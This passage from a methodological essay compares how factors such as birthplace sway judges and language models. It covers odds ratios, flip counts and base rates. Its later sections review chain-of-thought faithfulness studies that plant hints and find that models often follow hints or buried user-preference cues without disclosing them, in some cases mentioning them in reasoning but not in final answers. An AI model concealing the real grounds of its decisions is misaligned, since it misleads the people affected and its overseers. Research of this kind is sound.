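Glöckner used this conversion to argue that the rate of favorable rulings in the Israeli parole study fell too steeply for fatigue to explain. He took the rate to fall from 65% to 5%, which means the odds fell from 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The odds ratio is therefore about 35. Its logarithm is 3.56, and multiplying by √3/π gives a d of 1.96. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large.

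Laboratory studies of mental fatigue have found much smaller effects. Glöckner cites a review that put the average d between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for publication bias, and a replication by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, that found a d of 0.04. A d of 0.25 would lower a 65% success rate to about 54%, and a d of 0.04 to about 63%. Glöckner concedes that a day of real hearings may tire people more than a laboratory task.

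The figure of 1.96 depends heavily on the last few cases in each session. If the final rate had been 10%, d would be about 1.6, and if it had been 1%, d would be about 2.9. The second sample from the same boards also weakens the argument, because its fall from about 60% to about 30% gives a d of 0.7. The adjusted decline of 14 points over ten places gives about 0.3 if the rate started at 60%, which is close to the top of the laboratory range. So Glöckner had good reason to doubt the original decline, but his comparison is not strong evidence against a smaller effect of fatigue.

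### The same odds ratio at different starting rates

An odds ratio alone does not show how many decisions changed. If a foreign birthplace multiplies the odds of detention by 1.5, a detention rate of 50% rises to 60%, a change of 10 points, but a rate of 5% rises only to 7.3%, a change of 2.3 points. Converting the odds ratio to d gives 0.22 for both starting rates.

Converting percentage points to an odds ratio also requires the starting rate. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion. The odds ratio would be 1.16 if the starting approval rate were 50%, but 1.43 if it were 10%.

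Percentage points are easier to interpret, but the size of an effect in percentage points depends on how many of the cases are close. Suppose again that a factor multiplies the odds by 1.5 in every case. In a file designed to be close, with a starting rate of 50%, the effect is 10 points. If only a tenth of a court's cases are that close, and the rest are split evenly between starting rates of 1% and 99%, the average effect across the caseload is about 1.4 points. The war crimes appeal used weak precedents that left either result open, so the large effects it produced would probably be smaller in an ordinary caseload.

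### Why odds ratios shrink in a mixed caseload

Odds ratios also have a property called non-collapsibility. Suppose half of a court's cases are mild and half are severe, and a factor multiplies the odds of detention by 3 in each half.

| Cases | Without the factor | With the factor | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild half | 10% | 25% | 15 | 3 |
| Severe half | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3 |
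| All cases | 50% | 60.7% | 10.7 | 1.55 |

The overall odds ratio is about half of what it is in either group, and d falls from 0.61 to 0.24. This happens because odds rise more steeply as a probability approaches 100%, so the odds of an average probability are not the average of the odds. The effect is called non-collapsibility, and *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) stresses that it is a separate problem from confounding. Confounding cannot be the cause here, because the mixture of mild and severe cases is the same with and without the factor. The percentage-point difference does not have this problem, since 10.7 is the average of 15 and 6.4.

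Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, proved that the second result is general. The overall point difference is always a weighted average of the differences within groups, but no general set of weights produces the overall odds ratio from the odds ratios within groups. The size of the gap between the overall odds ratio and those within groups depends on the mixture of cases. In an example from *Rothman diagrams* (2023), two age groups both have an odds ratio of 1.537, but the overall odds ratio falls as low as 1.229 when the groups are nearly equal in size.

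Comparing odds ratios from a model's reruns with those from an experiment on judges can mislead. Running one model many times on one file gives an odds ratio for a single case, while an experiment in which each judge decides once gives an odds ratio across people who may lean in different directions. Suppose half the judges have a 10% chance of ruling a certain way and half have a 90% chance. A factor that triples every judge's odds will produce an odds ratio of only 1.55 across the group. If the same factor triples the odds of a model that starts at 50%, the odds ratio will be 3, and the model will wrongly appear to be more easily influenced than the judges.

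Non-collapsibility also complicates regressions on court records. *Rothman diagrams* notes that students often learn to detect confounding by checking whether an estimate changes when they adjust for another variable. With odds ratios, the estimate can change even when there is no confounding. For example, adding missed court dates to a regression can increase the coefficient for birthplace even if foreign-born and local-born defendants miss the same number of dates. Critics of the parole study wanted to know whether adjusting for lawyers had reduced the effect of queue position. A change in the log-odds coefficient would not have fully answered them, because non-collapsibility could have caused part of the change.

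### Models that always give the same answer

Odds ratios don't work well when a model makes the same decision in every run of a version. Suppose a model detains the man in all 20 runs with a foreign birthplace and releases him in all 20 with a local one. The difference is 100 percentage points, but the odds ratio requires dividing by zero. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count, which gives an odds ratio of 1,681. With 100 runs of each version, the same remedy gives 40,401. The model's behavior is the same in both experiments, so the increase reflects only the number of runs.

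If the model detains him in every run of both versions, the odds ratio is undefined and the remedy always produces exactly 1, whereas the difference in points is zero. The same happens with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the car accident case.

The usual d has a similar weakness for sentence lengths, because models' sentences can vary much less than judges' do, as *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found. Suppose a foreign birthplace adds three months to a sentence from either a judge or a model. If the standard deviation is 24 months for the judges' sentences and 3 months for the model's, d is 0.125 for the judges and 1 for the model. Reporting the effect in months avoids this discrepancy.

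### Sentences of zero months

Hu and colleagues added one month to every sentence before taking the logarithm, partly because zero has no logarithm. The extra month makes little difference to a sentence of several years, so a change in log months is close to a percentage change when sentences are long.

The choice of unit makes a large difference if the factor changes whether the defendant goes to prison at all. Suppose a model would give every defendant 12 months, but a factor leads it to impose no prison time in one case out of 20. The average sentence falls by 5%. The average change in log(1 + months) is −0.05 × ln 13 = −0.13, which looks like a fall of 12%. The same calculation gives a fall of about 26% in days and about 3% in years. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves that, when a change affects how many outcomes are zero, a suitable choice of unit can make the average effect on this kind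 of log scale as large or small as one likes.

In studies of real sentencing, the measured gap between groups also depends on whether defendants who avoid prison are included. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than white men's in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. When the Commission counted only prison sentences and left out probation, the gap was 4.7%. For Hispanic men, it fell from 11.2% to 1.9%. The larger figures also reflect judges' decisions about whether to imprison someone.

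*Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023) instead reports that Black defendants' federal sentences were about 19 months longer on average than white defendants'. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. Even as a percentage, the 19-month difference would not be comparable with the Commission's figures, because the calculations include different defendants and adjust for different factors.

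### Judges and models in percentage points

Percentage points are the best common unit for yes-or-no decisions, because they average correctly across cases and remain defined when a model always gives the same answer. A percentage-point difference is a different quantity from the percentage of decisions that changed. Sadhu and colleagues, for example, swapped the legal article and measured the shares of verdicts that changed. Those shares add changes in both directions, whereas a percentage-point difference subtracts changes in one direction from changes in the other.

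Some published results need converting first. Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on Posner and Saran's experiment, says that GPT-4o followed the precedent in over 90% of cases and the law students in 85%. If half the files contained each precedent, a decision-maker who ignored it would still agree with it half the time. The effect for one who follows it in a share f of cases is therefore 2f − 1, which is more than 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and 70 for the students.

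Arcuschin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions. Their formula treats the two versions of each application as if they came from unrelated applicants, which makes the interval too wide. The McNemar result implies a standard error of about 0.75 points, which gives an interval of 2.2 to 5.2. The formula's error explains why a third of their 52 published intervals include zero, even though every one of those biases passed a much stricter test.

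The table adds three results not yet discussed. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave a model past cases along with a new case, and changed the recorded outcomes of the past cases. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, compared how often Black and white defendants had to post money bail. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* studied a machine learning system that recommends whom to release before trial.

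| Study | Change or comparison | Cases and outcome | Decision-maker | Effect in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn | Unsympathetic instead of sympathetic defendant | War crimes appeal, conviction upheld | 32 US judges | 45 | ±25 to 30 |
| Liu and colleagues | Same | Same, in Chinese | 48 Chinese judges | 23 | ±23 |
| Posner and Saran | Same | Same, in English | GPT-4o | None detected | One model, one file |
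| Spamann and Klöhn | Unhelpful instead of helpful weak precedent | Same | US judges | None detected | Just over ±30 |
| Spamann and Klöhn | Same | Same | 91 law students | About 70 | ±15, from a news report |
| Posner and Saran | Same | Same | GPT-4o | Over 80 | From a news report |
| *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* | Different recorded outcomes in past cases | 34 fictional cases, approval | DeepSeek | 54 | 41 to 67 |
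| Arcuschin and colleagues | Minority instead of majority religion | Loan applications, approval | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 2.2 to 5.2 |
| Meier and colleagues | Ten places later in the queue | Israeli parole, request granted | Parole boards | −14 | Order may not have been random |
| Chen and Loecher | Local football win instead of loss | US asylum, request granted | Immigration judges | 1.4 | Similar weather findings failed |
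| Arnold, Dobbie and Yang | Black compared with white defendants | Money bail required | Bail judges | 3.6 | Groups may differ in other ways |
| *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* | White compared with equally risky Black defendants | Release recommended | Algorithm | 8 | Risk has to be estimated |

An estimand specifies the change, the cases, the decision-maker and the outcome. A study of judges and a study of a model always differ in the decision-maker, but they can share the other three. The American judges, the law students and GPT-4o all decided the same appeal with the same changes, so their estimands differ only in the decision-maker.

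Within that group, the contrast over precedent is more secure than the one over sympathy. An effect on the judges just too small to detect would be about 30 points, and even with the margin of error added, it would be below GPT-4o's 80. Spamann and Klöhn also tested whether the judges and students responded alike, and strongly rejected that hypothesis. The judges' gap on sympathy is much less certain, and a small effect on GPT-4o could have gone undetected.

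Other rows look similar only because they use the same unit. The bail gap of 3.6 points compares different people, while Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point gap compares two versions of one application. The gaps also point in opposite directions, since the bail gap disadvantaged Black defendants and the model favored religious minorities.

Equating the effects of precedent on judges and on DeepSeek would be the same mistake. Chinese judges upheld the conviction 46 points more often under the weakly unfavorable precedent than under the strongly favorable one, with a margin of about 34 points, and DeepSeek's effect was 54 points. But the judges had one precedent on a disputed question of law, while DeepSeek had a set of past cases marked with their outcomes. On the same 34 files DeepSeek had, the effect was only about 31 points for two other models, Luna and Haiku. Random variation probably doesn't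 explain those effects. When run twice without any past cases, each model gave the same decision on 32 of the 34 files, and on those files the effects were still 28 and 31 points.

When only equally risky defendants were compared, 77% of the bail algorithm's racial gap remained, as did about two-thirds of the gap that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found among New York judges. These shares are fractions of different totals, so they don't show that the algorithm treated Black defendants worse than the judges did. The algorithm's remaining gap was 8 points, out of a total of about 10 (8 divided by 0.77). The judges' two-thirds would also have to be converted to points before the two gaps could be compared.

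## How often an unstated ground decides a case

An effect in percentage points measures how far a factor shifts the average outcome, but not how many people would have received a different decision if the factor had been different. That number depends on base rates, meaning how common something is in a caseload.

Suppose a court hears 1,000 bail cases a year and judges order detention in 420 of them, so the base rate of the outcome is 42%. If 100 of the defendants are foreign-born, the base rate of the factor is 10%. If judges detained six of those 100 only because they were born abroad, foreign birth decided 0.6% of the court's cases. It would decide 3% if half of all defendants were foreign-born and judges treated them the same way. To compare the unstated grounds of judges and models, we need this third base rate, the share of all cases that the factor decides.

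### What two release rates can show

Suppose judges would release 60% of a group of defendants if every file showed a local birthplace, and 55% if every file showed a foreign one. The average effect is five points. Let R be the share of defendants whom the judges would release either way. Then 0.60 − R would go free only with a local birthplace, and 0.55 − R only with a foreign one, so the share of cases that flip is

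F = (0.60 − R) + (0.55 − R) = 1.15 − 2R.

R is at most 0.55, because the judges release only 55% of people under the foreign version. It is at least 0.15, because the judges detain 40% under one version and 45% under the other, and even if those groups did not overlap, they would still release the remaining 15% both times. F is therefore between 5% and 85%. The table shows the two extremes.

| What the judges would do | Fewest flips | Most flips |
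|---|---|---|
| Release either way | 55% | 15% |
| Release only with a local birthplace | 5% | 45% |
| Release only with a foreign birthplace | 0% | 40% |
| Detain either way | 40% | 0% |
| Total flips | 5% | 85% |

For any two rates p₁ and p₀, the same reasoning gives

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ F ≤ min(p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀).

The range is narrow when almost every case ends the same way. If the release rates are 98% and 97%, for example, at most 5% of cases can flip.

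Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the limits for flips in a single direction. Here, between 5% and 45% of defendants would be released only with a local birthplace. Tian and Pearl also showed that tightening these limits requires further data or assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that a foreign birthplace never helps a defendant. Under this assumption, the 40% in the third row of the table becomes zero, and exactly 5% of cases flip.

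Tian and Pearl also considered how likely it is that a detained man with a foreign birthplace would have been freed if his birthplace had been local. The judges detain 45% of defendants under the foreign version and 40% under the local one. Of every 45 people detained under the foreign version, at least five, and possibly all 45, would therefore have been freed under the local one. This puts the chance that birthplace made the difference for a randomly chosen detainee between 11% and 100%. American courts have often held someone responsible for a harm only if exposure more than doubled the risk, which, if there is no confounding, guarantees a chance above 50% that the exposure made the difference. A foreign birthplace raises the risk of detention only from 40% to 45%, so the man would fail that test even if birthplace had decided his case.

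### Whether influences run in one direction

Appeal court votes can be used to check how realistic monotonicity is, because several judges vote on the same case. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* compares two U.S. Supreme Court justices instead of two versions of a file. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas cast liberal votes 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%. In 4% of cases, Thomas took the liberal side and Ginsburg the conservative one, which monotonicity rules out.

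Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges*, looked for similar reversals in several courts. Two judges on a São Paulo appeal court decided 59 cases together. One was stricter in 14% of them and the other in 3%, so their rates of strict votes differ by 11 points, although they disagreed in 17% of cases. In 35% of the São Paulo court's divided cases and 42% of the U.S. Supreme Court's, at least one judge voted more harshly than a generally stricter colleague. The two percentages are hard to compare because nine justices form many more pairs than five judges do. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offenses but lenient toward white-collar crime.

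Sigstad found that these reversals mostly cancel out, so they do little to distort estimates of average effects in studies that use random assignment. But a count of flips has to include the reversals that cancel out in an average. His evidence concerns a change of judge, not of birthplace, but it makes monotonicity harder to assume. One judge may see a foreign birthplace as a reason to expect flight, while another worries that the man would lose his visa if detained.

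Researchers can narrow the range without assuming monotonicity by dividing the cases into groups, as Fischman suggests. Suppose half of the bail cases are mild, with release rates of 95% and 90% under the two versions, and half are severe, with rates of 25% and 20%. The overall rates are still 60% and 55%, but at most 15% of the mild cases and 45% of the severe ones can flip, so the maximum for the whole caseload falls from 85% to 30%. This helps only if the groups' release rates differ substantially.

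### Counting a model's flips

With a model, a researcher can run both versions of each file and count how often the decision flips. This count can be far from the average effect. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret an effect of three percentage points as about 30 influenced decisions per 1,000 applications, which is correct only if the factor never pushes decisions in the other direction. In their experiments, between 50 and 200 of every 1,000 pairs flipped. Some of those flips were noise, since they ran each version only once, so the number of decisions a factor really changed could be anywhere between the number implied by the average effect and the number of flips.

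Subtracting the noise floor seems the obvious correction, but it gives too low a figure. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of detention for one file under the two versions. Runs of different versions disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁). Runs of the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions, with probability p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀). The difference between these is

(p₁ − p₀)².

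If changing the birthplace always reverses the decision, the squared difference between the two detention rates is 1 and the subtraction gives the correct rate. But if the model detains the man in 85% of runs with a foreign birthplace and 70% with a local one, the subtraction gives only 2.25% (0.15 squared), although birthplace must have changed the decision in at least 15% of runs.

It is better to run each version of a file many times, estimate the absolute value of p₁ − p₀ for each file, and average over the files. Suppose a foreign birthplace raises the chance of detention by 15 points in half of the files and lowers it by 15 points in the rest. The average effect is zero, but this measure gives 15%.

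The measure needs many runs because it ignores the sign of each difference, so chance differences don't cancel out. If a model decides a file each way half the time and birthplace has no effect, 20 runs of each version will still show an apparent effect of about 13 percentage points on average. A researcher can estimate this error by comparing two batches of runs of the same version.

No such procedure exists for judges, so even a perfectly randomized experiment on them gives only a range for the number of flips.

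### Close cases and missing cases

A flip rate also depends on which cases the researchers study. Experimenters tend to choose close cases, where a factor is most likely to change the decision. If a factor has an effect of 10 percentage points in the closest fifth of a court's cases and none in the rest, an experiment that uses only a close case will find a 10-point effect, although the average across the caseload is two points.

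To turn the 45-point gap in the war crimes appeal into a rate for a whole court, researchers would need to know how many of the court's cases are equally close and whether sympathy affects them in the same way. Similarly, Arcuschin and colleagues' loan results come from invented applications, which may include more or fewer borderline applicants than a bank's real files.

The cases in court records are not a random sample of disputes. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that lawsuits tend to settle when both sides can predict the result, so the cases that reach judgment are more uncertain than the ones that don't. According to Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, nearly all later models of litigation and a large body of evidence support this basic insight. Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half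 of trials under certain conditions, but Klerman and Lee report that most other models do not support that prediction.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 disputes are close, and a party's birthplace would decide 40 of those and none of the others. Half of the close disputes and 90% of the clear ones settle, leaving judges with 100 close cases and 80 clear ones. If birthplace is unrelated to settlement, it will decide 20 of the 180 judgments, or 11%, compared with 4% of the original disputes. A model that responded to birthplace exactly as the judges do would appear to be influenced much less often if it received all 1,000 files.

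Selection can also hide an influence. If a lawyer knows that a judge is hard on foreign-born defendants, the client may plead guilty to a lesser charge to avoid a trial. The judge's attitude has then affected the outcome without producing a ruling that a researcher could study. Studies of published opinions have a similar problem if judges choose which rulings to publish, since they might publish only the well-reasoned ones.

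Fischman found evidence of this kind of selection in New York's immigration court. In 2,593 asylum cases brought by Chinese applicants in 2003, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89% depending on the judge. Applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw their claims if their judge rarely granted asylum, so Fischman counted those claims as unsuccessful. Spamann left such cases out when correcting the temperature study because the judge had not decided them. Both choices are reasonable, but Fischman's results include how applicants respond to their judge, while Spamann's cover only the judge's rulings.

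Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection effects are only partial, so changes in how often plaintiffs win can still reveal something about the law. But a researcher comparing judges with a model should give the model only the cases that the judges decided.

Some tests of models introduce the factor they study. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints of six kinds, such as an answer suggested by the user. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. Because Young added the hints, that figure doesn't measure how often hints decide answers in ordinary use. To calculate that rate, we would also need to know how often such hints occur. If one real case file in 200 contained a comparable hint, and the same share of those decisions changed, hints would decide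 about 0.14% of cases.

### How hard researchers have looked

Researchers can test far more factors on a model than on judges. Arcuschin and colleagues' system proposed 647 factors for its three tasks, and 321 remained after duplicates and faulty edits were removed. Testing these on seven models revealed the 52 unverbalized biases. The experiments on judges varied two or three factors at a time, such as the defendant, the precedent and the sentence anchor.

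Suppose judges and a model are each influenced by 20 unstated factors, and each factor shifts decisions by four points. With 2,000 pairs of files per factor, researchers would probably find most of the model's factors. With 32 judges, they would expect about one significant result from 20 tests, which is what chance would produce if none of the factors had an effect. A reader who compared the two lists of detected factors would conclude that the model was much worse, although the judges and the model were equally affected.

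The count for models also depends on how finely researchers divide the factors. Leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast, Arcuschin and colleagues report 49 biases, of which 22 concern gender, 21 concern race, ethnicity or religion, and six concern Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. Many of the 49 come from different ways of signaling the same trait to the same model, so one could fairly count about half a dozen kinds of bias instead.

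A count of known influences on judges has a different weakness, because it includes only those that researchers happened to investigate. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, lists elections, violence between communities, the previous decision, lunch breaks and football results. Norris used Canadian refugee appeals to measure how inconsistent judges are overall, rather than adding up such findings. One judge decides whether an appeal is arguable, and a second judge then hears the appeals that pass. If two first-stage judges let through the same number of appeals, the one whose appeals succeed more often at the second stage was better at picking out strong cases.

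Norris estimated that two judges with the same approval rate would disagree on 13% of appeals, and that each would reject 58% of the appeals the other approved. Comparing their approval rates would not reveal this disagreement. A later version of *Judicial Errors* uses weaker assumptions and compares judges whether or not they are equally strict. It finds disagreement in at least 17% of appeals, which is high given that judges approve only 14% of appeals on average.

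This approach avoids guessing which factors matter, but it doesn't count unstated grounds. Judges may disagree because they openly interpret the law differently, and a prejudice they share need not cause any disagreement, for example if every judge in a court were slightly harsher toward foreign-born defendants. To compare fairly how many factors influence judges and models, researchers would have to test the same list of factors on both, with enough cases to detect effects of the same size in each.

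### One model in many courtrooms

Judges' leanings can offset one another across a caseload. Suppose 100 judges decide equal numbers of cases. Half are five percentage points more likely to detain a foreign-born defendant than an otherwise identical local one, and the other half are five points less likely. Birthplace then has no effect on the court's overall detention rate. If a single model with a five-point leaning against foreign-born defendants replaced all 100 judges, it would detain 50 more people for every 1,000 foreign-born defendants.

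The leanings of many judges are unlikely to cancel exactly, but their average can be small. If each judge's leaning varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of five points, the average for 100 judges has a standard deviation of 5/√100, or half a point. Leanings cancel in this way only to the extent that they are independent, so a prejudice that judges share does not average out.

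Replacing the judges with several different models might not restore the balance. Leaving out Grok again, all 22 gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found favored women, and all 21 in the other demographic group favored minorities, although the models came from four companies. This suggests that models from different companies can lean the same way. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they did not test this.

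A foreign-born man who appears before one of the harsher judges faces a higher risk of detention, even if lenient judges offset the harsher ones on average. Fischman estimates that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about 29% to 52% of the New York asylum cases, so much can depend on which judge is assigned. Using a single model would remove this variation between judges, but every foreign-born defendant would face the same leaning.

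A shared leaning is easier to find, because every court's cases provide evidence about the same decision-maker, and the developer can try to correct it everywhere at once. But it is harder to escape on appeal. In the Canadian system, a second judge may see a refugee's case differently from the first. If a court used one model to decide and review cases, a second run might reverse a decision that was due to random variation, but the same leaning about the man's birthplace would remain.

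## Measuring whether reasons disclose the operative ground

The disclosure rate is the share of decisions changed by a factor in which the reasons cite that factor, so that the people affected could learn about it. If a foreign birthplace changed 60 of a court's bail decisions and the reasons cited it in 15 of them, the disclosure rate is 15/60, or 25%. Researchers have estimated this rate for many language models, usually by adding a hint to a question. They can't identify which of a judge's decisions a factor changed, but an experiment can still set an upper limit on the rate.

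### The planted-hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, adding material that pointed to a particular answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert. Young used a later version of the test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the response only if the model has switched to the hinted answer.
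4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of responses kept in step 3 that acknowledge the hint. The denominator excludes responses dropped in step 3 because the model ignored the hint in those cases and had no use of it to disclose.

Step 3 also removes much of the noise. If a model changes its answer on 9% of reruns of the same question, and is equally likely to switch to each of the other three options, it would switch to the hinted answer by chance about 3% of the time. The hints in Young's experiment changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model, so chance probably explains few of those switches. But in the loan experiment with religion, chance could account for about three quarters of the flips.

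Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in this way in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Among Young's 12 models, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the rate. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B are equally large, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

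Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his standard for acknowledgment was broader, and that the hosted model may have changed since the earlier test.

All these hints pointed to wrong answers, which may affect how often models mention them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A foreign birthplace might push a model toward a result that the law allows, so models could disclose it much more or less often than a hint that leads to a clear mistake.

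### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The share of responses counted as acknowledging a hint depends on the method used to classify them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 responses. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to review the responses the search had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods for each kind of hint.

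| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |
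| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The overall spread of 12.9 points hides a gap of 43 points for the professor hint. The two methods gave the same verdict on 56.5% of those responses, but given how often each method found acknowledgment, chance alone would have produced agreement on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06,

where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Nearly all the disagreement ran one way. In 883 of the 2,034 responses only the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgment, and in two only Sonnet did.

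A model might write that the professor favors B, work through the problem, and conclude that the answer is B. A phrase search counts this as acknowledgment, but a reader may think the model has presented B as its own conclusion. The question given to Sonnet is closer to the disclosure test used here, which requires the reasons to cite the ground and not just repeat it. But Young had no human labels to check Sonnet's verdicts against, so they may not be correct.

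The method even affects which models look most open. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Since a change of method can reorder models that took the same test, it could easily also produce a difference between one team's hand-coded rate for judges and another team's machine-coded rate for models.

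### Which text corresponds to a judicial opinion

These rates all describe the chain of thought. Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. The gap was 23 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 93.0% of the chains of thought referred to the hint and none of the final answers did.

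Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. Part of the gap may instead come from the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer. A reply that gives a letter and perhaps a sentence or two of explanation has little room to mention a professor.

A model's final answer resembles a judicial opinion more closely than its chain of thought does, because the answer and the opinion are both written for a reader after the decision-maker has thought about the case. A chain of thought is more like a judge's private notes, which the parties never see. Comparing the 69.7% rate from chains of thought with the rate for judges' opinions would therefore compare private notes with published reasons. The 28.6% rate comes from final answers and so is a better comparison, but a reply to a multiple-choice question is a poor substitute for an opinion,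 and Young's keyword search counted any mention.

The rate that matters also depends on who can read the text. Suppose a model's chain of thought includes the possibility that the man in the bail case could flee to the country where he was born, but its final reasons include only his missed court dates. An official who monitors the chain of thought would find the ground. The man would find it only if the court also gave him the chain of thought, and no judge provides such a record of their own thinking.

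### Cues buried in a file

A planted hint is usually a plain sentence next to the question, whereas a man's birthplace may appear in a long case file only in an interpreter's note or a relative's address. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters where and how such information appears in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on disputed questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included information about the user's leanings.

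In some versions, a short summary stated the user's preference. In others, the model had to infer it from raw emails, messages or browsing history. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in a document that the model appeared to have retrieved with a tool. They counted disclosure only if the chain of thought stated a decision to adapt the answer to the preference.

Every model disclosed less when it had to infer the preference than when it was stated, and less when the information came from a retrieved document than from the user's message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B. In a separate check on 11 of the models, all could usually identify the preference from the raw material, so failure to understand it can't be the main reason they didn't disclose it.

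The denominator is looser than in the hint test because Gema and colleagues included every answer that took the user's side, unless the model had taken a firm position without the cue. Each question had only two sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's preference, so coincidence may account for many of the matches. If models paid less attention to retrieved documents, coincidence could also explain part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that a disclosure rate measured with conspicuous hints may be too high for facts buried in a case file.

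Gema and colleagues also report the share of all responses in which the model followed the cue without disclosing it. For every model, this undisclosed share was higher when the cue came in a retrieved document than when it came in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most seven percentage points. If f is the share of responses that follow the cue and D is the disclosure rate, the undisclosed share is f(1 − D). A model that follows half of all cues and discloses 60% of the time leaves the influence unstated in 20% of its responses, while one that follows a tenth of them and never discloses leaves it unstated in 10%. A model or judge with a lower disclosure rate can therefore leave fewer grounds unstated.

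### Silence as incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any readable explanation has to leave most of them out, though what it includes may still be accurate.

They began by repeating the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then took the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the removed text must have contributed to the original answer. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% in one of them. They also traced the hint's effect through the model and found that part of the effect could pass through a chain of thought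 that didn't mention the hint. In the bail case, a foreign birthplace might lead a model to discuss the missed court dates at greater length, and this might then lead it to order detention.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 explanations for each question. If n of these lead to the hinted answer and c of the n mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

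1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B when k was 16, although it stayed below 50% for the other two models. With an answer hidden in the question's data or marked by black squares, more attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor was incompleteness.

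The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. If every explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A steep rise therefore shows only that the rate for a single explanation is above zero, and a flat line shows that it is close to zero. The size of that single-explanation rate matters in court because a defendant normally receives only one explanation.

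The objection also doesn't change the disclosure rate, because an omitted ground is unstated whether we call the reasons unfaithful or incomplete. The finding is still useful to the lawyer in the bail case, who could run the model 16 times and read all the explanations. With some models and some facts, one of the explanations would probably mention the birthplace.

### Predicting decisions in altered cases

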